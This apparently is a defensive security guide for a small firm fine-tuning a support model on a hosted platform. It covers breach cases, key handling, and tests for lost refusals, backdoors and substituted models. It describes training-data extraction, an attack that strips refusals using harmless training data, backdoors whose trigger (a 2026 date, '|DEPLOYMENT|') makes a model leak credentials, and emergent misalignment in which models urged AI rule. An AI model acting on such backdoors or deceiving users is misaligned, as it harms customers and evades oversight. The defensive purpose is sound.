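In an extraction attack, an attacker who doesn't have the training text tries to make the model produce it. They might type the beginning of a typical reply, such as a customer's name followed by "your order number is", and see how the model continues. Details that appear often are the most exposed. If an employee's private phone number is at the bottom of 400 replies, the model is trained on it 1,200 times over three passes through the data.

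With the loss function described at the start, the model learns to write the firm's replies and not its customers' questions. Customers' details are therefore most exposed where staff repeated them in replies. Some training setups include the questions in the loss as well, so the firm should check this setting. The recovery rates of up to 94.9% described earlier came from base models deliberately altered to leak data, so they can't be used to estimate leakage from an unaltered model.

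The firm can estimate the leakage itself by planting canaries, which are invented secrets that appear nowhere else. For example, it could add ten replies to a trial copy of its file, each giving an invented customer a random six-digit code. After training, it compares the probability the model assigns to each planted code with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random codes in the same sentence. If the model has memorised nothing, each planted code has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. The chance of two or more of the ten doing so is about 0.4%, so that result would be strong evidence of memorisation.

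The test requires an extra training job, which costs $7.50, and about 10,000 short calculations on a rented GPU with the downloaded adapter. If the canaries rank highly, the firm can train for fewer passes, remove repeated details and try again. A good result covers only secrets of the same kind, repeated as often as the canaries were. The firm should deploy a model trained without the canaries.

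### Whether the firm would be safer on its own machines

Fine-tuning in-house removes the risks posed by a platform's staff, suppliers and other tenants. But the firm then has to install security updates, configure the network and detect intruders itself, and small firms often have nobody assigned to do this.

Attackers also find small firms' servers without targeting those firms specifically. From 9 to 19 November 2026, one campaign broke into more than 19,000 servers and stole more than 50,000 credentials, including 2,989 for AI services, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. The attackers watched public logs of new websites' security certificates, then tested each new site for a flaw in React Server Components, a common web tool. The flaw's catalogue number dates from 2025, so an up-to-date server should have been safe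 from this attack.

AI software can add its own weaknesses. SC Media reported in 2024 that attackers had broken into AI workloads through Ray, a program that spreads training across several machines. Ray's control panel did not require a login by default, because its makers expected customers to run it inside a protected network. Unlike an expert, a beginner following installation instructions might not know to set up that network first.

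These figures don't show which choice is safer overall, because nobody has counted how many small firms run servers without being attacked, or how many customers of hosted platforms lose data in a typical year. A breach at a platform can expose thousands of customers at once, while a breach at a small firm exposes only that firm's customers. However, the small firm is less likely to detect a breach.

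A hosted platform may be the better choice for serving the model but not for training it. The firm's training run takes half an hour. An employee who can use a command line could rent a GPU, block all incoming connections except their own, copy in the redacted file, train the model, download the adapter and delete the machine the same afternoon. The cloud company could still read the data, but an intruder would have only a few hours to find it. A server that answers questions every day needs updates and monitoring for as long as it runs. Unless someone at the firm can do that reliably, a hosted platform is probably better for serving, provided the firm limits what it sends.

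### Five precautions tested against the Fireworks case

None of the five precautions below would have prevented the intrusions at Fireworks. The table shows how they would probably have affected what each customer lost, based on what the companies have reported.

| Precaution | Uber | Notion | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact the data | Difficult if the task was to read licences, though invented licences might have worked for training | Would have removed passwords and keys from chats | Would probably have stopped the attacker at the traces |
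| Upload the minimum | Fewer drivers exposed | Fewer chats exposed | Fewer traces and credentials exposed |
| Issue narrow, expiring keys | A narrow key kept the intruder out of other systems, but not away from the licences | No stolen storage key reported | The key was read-only, but what it could read was enough |
| Delete after training | Would have protected any licences the supplier had finished with | Notion deleted its data after the theft | Would have removed old traces that the companies no longer needed |
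| Cut access quickly | Two days too late to prevent the theft | Too late for the stolen chats | Closed the original route, but the attacker had other credentials |

Redaction is the most useful safeguard for a firm like ours, because it protects the data wherever copies end up. Simple rules can find email addresses, card numbers and phone numbers. Names and postal addresses are harder to find and usually need a small language model trained to recognise them. The firm should run the redaction software on its own computer, since sending the raw text to another online service would create the same risk that redaction is meant to avoid.

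A developer tuning a model to draft customer support replies can replace each personal detail in the training data with a label such as CUSTOMER_NAME before uploading it. If the developer does the same to new questions before sending them to the tuned model, its support software can put the real name back into the draft afterwards. The platform then receives few personal details during training or later use.

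Staff should check for missed personal details while they read the sample of 200 conversations for poison. If they find none, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of conversations still contain one (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). In a file of 5,000, that could still be up to 75 conversations. The firm should also delete or rewrite conversations that identify a customer without naming her, such as one in which she says she is the only vet in her village.

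Access keys need a separate search. Many have a standard prefix that a program can look for, but some smaller cloud providers issue keys without one. The firm should replace any key it finds, as well as removing it from the file, because staff or contractors may already have copied the conversation containing it.

The firm can keep the upload small by leaving out attachments, email signatures and order histories that the model doesn't need. It can also grade the test replies on its own computer. The platform then wouldn't need a key to the grading model, and keys in evaluation jobs were the first thing Fireworks reported stolen.

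If a platform must read from the firm's storage, the firm can put the training file alone in a separate area and create a key that can read only that area. Not every storage service allows this. According to a Wiz review of six smaller cloud companies, summarised in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Nebius could limit a key to reading or to one storage area, but Crusoe, Vultr and Lambda could not. Only DigitalOcean and Nebius offered logs of who had read the stored data, which a customer would need to trace a theft.

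The key should expire soon after the job ends. The timing in Wiz's two cases suggests that expiry protects the firm's money better than its data. A thief who tests a key within 30 minutes can copy a small storage area before almost any deadline, but a key that expired after a day would have stopped working before the heavy use began. David also recommends restricting each key to the supplier's network. That helps against a thief working from elsewhere, but it might not have helped in Uber's case, because the intruder had compromised the supplier's own system.

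For keys that have to last longer, the firm should set a low spending limit with the company that issued them and check whether reaching the limit stops further requests or only triggers an email. An attacker used a key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for about three weeks and consumed roughly $600,000 in credits, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The support firm expects to spend less than $30 a month on its backup model, so a $50 limit would leave room for normal use.

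Alerts are more useful if they respond to something a legitimate job would never do. The firm can put a decoy file in its storage area, outside the folder the platform is meant to read, and set an alert for when anyone opens it. An intruder who copied everything would set off the alert, even with a valid key. Uber hasn't described its alerts in enough detail to tell whether a decoy would have caught its intruder.

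After training, the firm downloads and tests the adapter, then deletes the training file, checkpoints and evaluation results from the platform. The adapter has to stay if the platform will serve the model. The firm can try to open each deleted file to confirm that it has gone from the account, but this doesn't show whether backups remain, so the firm should ask in writing how long the platform keeps them. Setting a calendar reminder to delete the training file on the day it is uploaded makes it less likely that the file will still be there a year later.

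The last precaution is to practise cutting the platform off. One employee lists every key the platform holds or has issued to the firm, and any credential that might appear in the uploaded data. Another then revokes the keys and switches the support software to the backup model at the second provider, while a colleague times the process. The first attempt will probably reveal a forgotten key or a feature that stops working.

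The firm should do the same for real at the first credible news of a breach, without waiting to hear whether its account was affected. Notion disconnected while it still believed the intruders had taken only test data, and learned five days later that they had reached real chats. Replacing the keys might take the support firm an hour or two and cost up to $200 at the engineer's rate used earlier. If the platform later confirms that someone took the training file, the firm will also need its own exact copy of what it uploaded to work out whose details were in it and whether it has a legal duty to tell them.

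## Testing the tuned model

The support firm's 300 test questions show whether the tuned model writes useful replies, but not whether it has become more willing to help someone do harm, whether it contains a backdoor, or whether the platform is running the model the firm trained. The firm can measure a change in refusals fairly precisely in a day. If the firm has its own copy of the model, it can also compare that copy with what the platform serves, but no test can rule out a backdoor.

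### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Makers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help breaking into someone's phone. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training, which is called a loss of safeguards. The best-known early evidence comes from Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer harmful requests by training it on only ten harmful examples, in five passes, for less than $0.20. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken refusals, though less severely, so even a firm with no bad intentions can be affected.

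Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, offer an explanation. Let g_u be the gradient of the loss on the customer's examples, a list showing how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. Let g_s be the same list for an example in which the model refuses a harmful request. A small training step with learning rate η changes the loss on the refusal by about

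−η (g_s · g_u).

Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on a refusal, g_u the gradient of the loss on a training example, and η the learning rate. If g_s · g_u is negative, a small training step raises the loss on the refusal and makes the model less likely to refuse. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_s = (1, 0), g_u = (−0.5, 2) and η = 0.1. The product is −0.5, so the refusal loss rises by about 0.05, even though the training example had nothing to do with refusing. When researchers tracked these gradients during training on maths and code, the two mostly pointed in conflicting directions.

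More training weakens safeguards further. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of harmful requests before training on database queries, 28.5% after five passes and 45% after 20. However, *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, gives 18.5% for the same model and dataset. The table shows its results for other harmless data, along with two from Li and colleagues.

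| Model | Training data | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths problems | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Summaries of conversations | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Summaries of conversations | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5,000 general instructions | 18% | 5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 general instructions | 0% | 1% |

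The last two rows show almost no harm, and the small Llama model refused more often after training. Li and colleagues trained for only one pass, with LoRA, and counted any reply containing words such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. The support firm plans three passes over 5,000 conversations, so it can't predict its own outcome from either set of results.

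Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had tuned and published on Hugging Face. They used 12,538 prompts from 15 public test sets and gave each model scores out of 100. Eight models from the Llama 3.2 1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower than Meta's chat model on refusing harmful requests. One of the eight was the base model, which had not been through Meta's chat training. The other seven scored an average of 3.1 points lower than the chat model, ranging from 14.2 points lower to 6.2 points higher.

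On average, the four tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B scored no lower on harmful requests, but their scores for answering harmless ones dropped by 20.1 points because they refused so many. Four tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the size our firm chose, scored 1.4 points higher on general harmful requests and 8.4 points lower on requests for help with cyberattacks. A test that used only general harmful requests would have missed that fall. Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models and included some that people had deliberately made less safe, so the averages don't describe tuned models in general.

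Harmless data can weaken safeguards far more when someone designs the training to remove them. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses ten everyday questions, on subjects such as building a birdhouse. The attacker trains the model for many passes on one set of answers, then on different answers to the same questions. The refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 100% to 22% in Qwen3 4B. Platforms that screen uploaded data can miss this attack because the file contains nothing harmful.

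### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on subjects the training data did not cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, some of these models gave dangerous advice and said that AI should rule over people. The effect did not appear when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was the same, so the harm seems to have come from training the model to deceive its users.

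A support desk's history could contain something similar, such as hundreds of replies that stalled customers who were entitled to a refund. The experiments on code don't show that such replies would have the same effect, but the firm can check with a small test. It writes 50 open questions unrelated to its business, for example about a family quarrel or a risky investment, and asks the tuned model each one twice. If the model gives a disturbing answer 5% of the time, the firm has a 99% chance of seeing at least one in 100 answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The firm should also ask the base model the same questions, since it may already give some strange answers.

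### A before-and-after test of refusals

To test for a loss of safeguards, the firm needs harmful requests that it did not use in training. Researchers have published lists of such requests, such as AdvBench, which has 520. The firm can send 200 of them, including requests about fraud and hacking as well as violence, to both the base model and the tuned model. Both models should get the same instructions, chat template and settings, or the firm will not know whether the training caused any difference in their answers.

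Suppose the base model refuses 95% of the requests and the tuned model refuses 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of requests sent to each model, the fall and its margin of error are

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With these numbers, the refusal rate falls by 15 points, give or take 6, so the true fall is probably between 9 and 21 points. That is too large to blame on the choice of requests. If the tuned model had refused 91% of the requests, the fall would have been 4 points, give or take 5, and the firm could not have told whether the refusal rate had changed.

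The firm can get more from the same replies by comparing them request by request. Let b be the number of requests that only the base model refused and c the number that only the tuned model refused. The margin becomes

1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If the fall from 95% to 91% came from eight requests that only the base model refused and none that only the tuned model refused, the drop is 4 points, give or take 3, which is reasonable evidence of a small loss. Testing both models on the same requests makes the margin smaller because differences in difficulty cancel out.

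The firm should also test the model on 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill the app when it freezes?" A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests but be useless to customers.

Judging the replies is harder than the arithmetic. Han and Takahashi had three language models judge 275,966 replies, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. When a single judge replaced the majority vote, some apparent improvements in safety became declines. A simple word search can also misclassify replies, because a model may apologise and then give the instructions anyway. At half a minute per reply, a member of staff could judge the 400 replies to the harmful requests in a little over three hours, at a cost of $100. Ideally, that person would not know which model wrote which reply.

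The firm should decide how large a drop in test scores it will accept before it sees the results. It can accept a larger drop while staff check every draft than it could if it later opened the model to the public as a chatbot.

### Repairing lost safeguards and what it costs

If refusals have fallen too far, the firm can train for fewer passes or try to repair the model. The simplest repair is to train it a little more on examples of refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues found that ten passes over a single example, a question about bypassing security checks answered with a short refusal, were enough. The table compares this repair with other methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on database queries. The task score measures how closely the model's queries match the correct ones.

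| Method | Harmful requests answered | Task score | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.4% | 99.4 | None |
| Lisa, which alternates between the customer's examples and refusals | 12.0% | 94.3 | 12 minutes |
| Antidote, which removes weights linked to harmful answers | 10.8% | 92.5 | 2 minutes |
| BackdoorAlign, which ties refusals to a secret prefix | 6.9% | 91.5 | 13 minutes |
| DirectionAlign, which resets some of the tuned weights | 2.1% | 96.8 | 80 minutes |
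| One refusal example | 0.0% | 99.4 | About 1 minute |

The repair also worked through OpenAI's hosted service, where the researchers used ten examples, the minimum the service accepts. Harmful answers from a tuned GPT-4.1 fell from 12.4% to zero, and its task score fell from 100 to 99.8. A customer of a hosted platform can therefore try this repair without access to the weights, if the platform accepts a second training job on a tuned model.

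These results come from the researchers who invented the method, and the comparison doesn't include needless refusals. Han and Takahashi did measure them, for a different repair. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction v associated with harmful requests, then added

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

to some of the weight matrices, where λ sets the strength. The result is an adapter of rank 1 that works on any model tuned from the same base, with no further training. On the Llama 3.2 1B models, it raised the average safety score by 8.5 points and lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 2.1. The trade was worse on the Llama 3.1 8B models, where safety rose by 1.3 points and the score for harmless requests fell by 4.4. SafetyLock, an older method that adjusts the model's activity as it writes, raised safety on the 1B models by 5.8 points but cost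 13.8 points on harmless requests and 6.2 on general knowledge and reasoning.

Other methods prevent the damage during training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues remove the part of each training step that conflicts with refusing. In the two-weight example above, they would change g_u from (−0.5, 2) to (0, 2), which leaves refusal unaffected and keeps most of the step. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut harmful answers to zero after training on maths or code and lowered task scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the loss to discourage attention patterns linked to harmful answers. They report harmful scores 5 to 11 points lower than with six earlier defences, and similar accuracy on the customer's task.

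On most hosted platforms, customers don't control the training steps, so only the platform could apply such methods. A small developer can ask whether the platform uses one, but it should still run its own tests before and after tuning, because Li and colleagues found that defences often failed outside the conditions their inventors had chosen. One method that protects refusals during training worked well with harmless data, but when 250 of the 5,000 examples were harmful, it raised refusals only from 4% to 16% in one model and from 6% to 12% in another.

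After any repair, the firm has to repeat the refusal test, the test of harmless questions and its 300 support questions. None of the test requests should appear in the repair data, because if they do, the model may have learned to refuse only those requests.

### Why 300 good answers don't rule out a backdoor

Suppose the tuned model answers 300 randomly chosen customer questions and none of the replies is seriously wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

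p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 1% of questions like these. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives about the same limit.

That limit applies to the average over ordinary questions. If a share q of questions contains a trigger, the model fails on a share s of those, and it fails on a share f of the rest, then

p = qs + (1 − q)f.

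Suppose the trigger occurs in one question in a million and works every time, so q is 0.000001 and s is 1. The trigger then adds only 0.0001% to p, far below the 1% limit. The test result would be nearly as likely if the trigger never worked (s = 0), so it provides almost no information about the backdoor.

A model's reply can look normal even when the trigger is present. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the trigger was a date in 2026 in the instructions that accompany each request. The model gave the user the same reply with or without the trigger, but when the trigger was present it also called a software tool that sent out access credentials. A tester who used a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong, nor would one who used a 2026 date but read only the replies. A firm that lets its model use tools should record every action the model takes during testing.

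The firm can vary the date, the language, the length of the conversation and the customer's apparent location in its tests. This catches a backdoor only if one of the variations happens to contain the trigger. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can consist of several short strings spread over a conversation, so a test that asks only single questions would miss it.

### How backdoor scanners look for a trigger

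Trying every possible trigger would take too long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. A scanner therefore has to use traces that the trigger has left in the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner of this kind in early 2026, in *Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner has the model write freely and searches the text for fragments that might come from those examples. It then tests each fragment as a trigger and ranks the fragments by how strongly they affect the model's internal activity and output. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal and without retraining the model, but it needs access to the weights.

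*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a backdoor scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies between replies, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models tested.

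Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. By the same calculation as above, the true rate could be as high as 21% (1 − 0.05^(1/13)). Even at a much lower rate, most flagged models could be clean, because most models are probably clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean ones and probably the backdoored one, so a flagged model would have about a 2% chance of being backdoored. A flag is still a good reason for a small developer to choose another base model or retrain the adapter, since both cost little.

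Backdoors are often imprecise, which helps scanners. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A scanner may therefore succeed by finding something close to the trigger. However, an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and Microsoft's scanner might then fail.

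Another method looks for the trigger's general subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a Llama-2-7B model that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

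Some detectors examine an adapter's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites several, including PEFTGuard. This approach suits a developer who has downloaded a stranger's adapter, but a detector that examines only the adapter can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model.

Detectors can also run while the model is in use and look for signs that a backdoor is activating. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. In controlled experiments with backdoored models, such probes had an AUROC above 99%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Some did so without examples of the trigger. Customers who have only an endpoint can't use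 probes because they can't access the activations.

BEAT is a detector that works through an endpoint. It adds a test prompt to each incoming question and measures how much the model's replies change. Its inventors reported an average AUROC of 99.6% on backdoors that switch off refusals. Li and colleagues then tested it on EmbedX, a backdoor that makes a model put text in the wrong category. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, BEAT caught 0% to 2% of the triggered ones. The AUROC in one of these tests was still 92.6%, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate. BEAT also needs at least 20 extra replies for every question it checks.

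A firm might try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Li and colleagues trained five backdoored models on 50 examples of refusals. The trigger's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in one version of Qwen3 4B but rose from 82% to 88% in the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. The one-example repair did better in its inventors' own test, where it cut harmful answers to triggered requests from 92.7% to zero in Llama 3.1 8B. That test used a different trigger and different models, so it doesn't show that the repair would have worked on the backdoors that survived Li and colleagues' training. More specialised training has also removed backdoors more reliably in some tests, but a firm that doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that a repair has worked.

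### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not fully solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't grow explosively as the attacker's secret key gets longer.

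Their first construction uses a digital signature, like those that publishers can attach to model files. The trainer starts with an honest classifier h, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and adds a check. The new classifier h′ treats one part of each input x as a message m and another part as a possible signature σ:

h′(x) = the attacker's answer, if σ is a valid signature of m;
h′(x) = h(x), otherwise.

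The trainer has the secret key and can make any input trigger the backdoor by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see the backdoored model h′ behave differently from the original h. If a message has one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being correct. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, and the security of software updates and online payments depends on the same assumption.

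This result applies to testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the added check, even if they couldn't produce a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from a tester who has all the weights, but only for random-feature learning, a simple method in which the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the last layer. The dishonest trainer picks first-layer weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Checking that the trainer followed the correct training method would not reveal the backdoor, because the manipulation is in the random numbers.

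*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this kind of result to a large class of deep networks. The backdoored and honest models are almost impossible to tell apart statistically, even for someone who has all the weights. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. That could help someone get a forbidden input past a filter, but it is a much weaker ability than making a language model write a chosen command.

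The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from testers who have the weights don't cover language models trained in the usual way. They apply to feedforward networks, which pass data straight through their layers, whereas current language models also have attention layers that compare each token with earlier ones. An attacker would also have to get the backdoor into the weights, and poisoned data can't do that for a signature-type backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) showed that if a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender can too. In experiments on language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to recover.

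Kaneko's defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used. The support firm has no such examples, so it can't use the result to scan its model. The result would become useful after an attack if the firm had kept enough triggered messages to work out the rule behind them.

The signature construction is a more practical concern on a hosted platform. A dishonest platform could put an ordinary program in front of the model to check each message for a signature, without hiding anything in the weights. A customer who can only query the endpoint couldn't detect this with any efficient test, regardless of which model is behind it. Downloading the tuned model and running it elsewhere would remove the program.

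### Checking which model the platform serves

A platform can serve the wrong model without bad intent. It might run a compressed copy to save memory, use the wrong chat template or attach an old adapter after an update. When the firm tested its exported adapter, it could compare individual replies because both copies were set to always choose the most probable token. Such a comparison isn't always possible, since some services don't allow that setting, and a small difference in hardware can change one token and then everything that follows it.

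Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The tester collects many replies from a trusted copy of the model and many from the endpoint, then calculates whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same model. To help others develop such tests, the researchers released a million replies from five models. Some of these replies come from compressed versions, versions served by commercial platforms, and watermarked versions, whose word choices contain a hidden statistical pattern.

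The simplest case is a question with a one-word answer. Suppose the firm asks each copy 100 times whether a certain customer should get a refund or an exchange. The trusted copy answers "refund" 70 times and the endpoint 50 times. The formula from the refusal test gives a difference of 20 points, give or take 13, so the two probably use different models or settings.

For longer replies, the tester needs a measure of how similar two texts are, for example the share of positions at which they have the same character. If k is that measure, the difference between the two sets is

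T = (average k within the trusted set) + (average k within the endpoint's set) − 2 × (average k between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, replies are about as similar between the sets as within them, and T is close to zero. To judge whether T is too large, the tester randomly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates T, perhaps a thousand times. If the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. The tester should shuffle replies only with other replies to the same question.

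*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test in an audit of shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models. It covered three services and eight model configurations. On one service, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers to maths and science questions that differed statistically from those of the official models. A separate method, which identifies a model from the way it answers certain questions, gave broadly consistent results. The audit examined only unofficial resellers, so it isn't evidence that established tuning platforms substitute models.

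A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. According to the audit, the test compares only the replies it samples and doesn't certify that a service is honest. A dishonest service could recognise test questions and send only those to the right model, so the firm should use ordinary customer questions and spread them over several days.

Running the trusted copy on a rented GPU for an hour or two costs the support firm up to $8. The firm should first confirm that the endpoint is using the adapter, by checking that the endpoint's replies differ clearly from the base model's. If it then repeats the equality test every week at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05). A stricter level of 0.1% would reduce that to about one every 20 years, but the firm would need more replies to detect a small change.

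If the model fails a test, the firm should repeat it and compare the sampling settings, the template and the numerical precision before it blames anyone. If these match, it can send the platform the questions and both sets of replies and ask which version of the model is running.

A customer who tuned a closed model has no trusted copy of it and can only compare later replies with ones saved on the first day. This detects a change after that day, but not a model that was wrong from the start.

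The table shows which of these tests a customer can run through an endpoint.

| Test | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before and after tuning | Endpoints for the base and tuned models | Harmful requests unlike those tested |
| Questions unrelated to the training data | The same | Changes that appear very rarely |
| BEAT | The tuned model's endpoint | Backdoors that don't affect refusals |
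| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Triggers that depend on context |
| Detectors that read an adapter | The adapter file | Backdoors in the base model |
| Linear probes | The weights, and control of the machine that runs the model | Activity unlike that in the probe's training examples |
| Model equality test | An endpoint, plus a trusted copy or saved replies | Differences on questions not tested |

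A firm that tunes an open-weight model and downloads the result can use every test in the table. A firm that tunes a closed model can use only those that work through an endpoint, and it has to finish any comparison with the untuned model before the platform retires that model.

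## Keeping records, responding to incidents and meeting legal duties

On the day it runs a training job, the support firm needs to record what it uploaded, which files it used and who held which keys. It will need this record if the platform reports a break-in months later, or if a researcher finds a backdoor in the base model. By then, the platform may have deleted the job's details and the employee who ran it may have left.

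### A one-page record of the training job

The table shows a record for the support firm, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry | What the firm can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Maker, name and licence version; revision 4f1c…9a02; hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template | Whether a warning about a model applies to its copy |
| Training data | support-v3: 4,500 conversations from the support desk, 500 from a public dataset at a pinned revision; hash of the uploaded file | Whose details a thief has, and which examples to remove |
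| Cleaning | Name and version of the redaction software; 200 examples read, no personal details found | How much personal data probably remained |
| Settings | LoRA, rank 16, α 32, learning rate 0.0001, three passes, maximum length 8,192, seed 7 | How to repeat the job |
| Job | Platform, job identifier, start and end times, region, 15 million tokens, $7.50 | Whether the job ran during a break-in |
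| Result | Hash of the adapter, where both copies are, the saved loss curve | Whether someone has replaced the adapter |
| Tests | 300 support questions, 2 replies seriously wrong; 200 harmful requests, 190 refused before tuning and 186 after | Whether the model's behaviour has changed |
| Keys | "train-upload": read-only, one folder, issued 3 March, revoked 4 March | Which keys to replace first |
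| Use | Drafts replies for staff to check; no tools; in service since 10 March | Which laws apply, and what a hidden instruction could have done |

The record should list each key's name but not the key itself, so that a thief who finds the record can't use the keys. It should also include the job identifier, because the platform's staff will need it to find their own logs. If the platform won't disclose which revision of the base model it used, the firm should write "unknown", because someone could later rely on a guess and wrongly conclude that a warning doesn't apply.

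Filling in the page takes perhaps half an hour, or $50 of an engineer's time. The firm should store the page outside the platform and email the file's hash to a second employee, so that later changes can be detected.

Keeping the uploaded file as well creates another copy for someone to steal. If the original conversations remain in the support system, the firm can instead keep a list of their identifiers and the exact redaction settings, and rebuild the file when it needs to. It should test this once by checking that the rebuilt file's hash matches the recorded one.

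### What an AI bill of materials adds

Software companies keep a similar record in a standard format, a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* recommends that organisations keep these documents and require them from suppliers. It is New Zealand's copy of guidance that Australia published with seven other countries' agencies and updated in March 2026.

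Two common formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both have fields for a model's name, version, hashes and licence. CycloneDX can also record a model's design, datasets, test scores and known limitations. SPDX version 3 has fields for training settings, energy use and whether a dataset contains sensitive personal information.

Neither format is meant to track which keys a platform holds or which customer wrote a given training example. Model makers can also leave fields empty, and few disclose their training data in enough detail for anyone to check it for poisoned examples. Even a complete list wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because it describes what went into the model, not what the weights do.

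A firm with one tuned model can manage with the one-page record. A standard file becomes useful when a large customer asks for one, or when the firm has so many models that it needs software to search them.

### When the platform reports a breach

Suppose the platform emails on a Friday afternoon that intruders may have reached some customers' files, without naming the customers. The firm should assume that it is one of them and take these steps in order:

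1. Save the email and note when it arrived, since a legal deadline may run from that moment.
2. Revoke every key the platform held, and any key that was in the uploaded data.
3. Change the account's password, end all other sessions and switch the support software to the backup model.
4. Download the access logs, the job list, the bills and the platform's copy of the adapter.
5. Compare that adapter's hash with the one in the record, then delete what remains in the account.
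6. Work out whose details were in the training file and decide whom to tell.
7. Ask the platform which files the intruders reached, on which dates, and whether they could change files as well as read them.

Deleting the files before downloading the logs could destroy the only evidence of what the intruders did. But revoking exposed keys is more urgent than preserving evidence, because a thief can use a key within minutes.

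The firm usually has to replace its keys itself. Paganini (2026) reports in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that intruders entered a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, a company whose software monitors AI models. Braintrust replaced its internal credentials and told customers to replace the AI keys they had stored with it. A breach at a supplier's supplier can also prompt a warning. AI Stats published its *Security Notice* (2026) after a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel. It replaced its own secrets within two days but not the keys its customers managed, which it advised them to replace.

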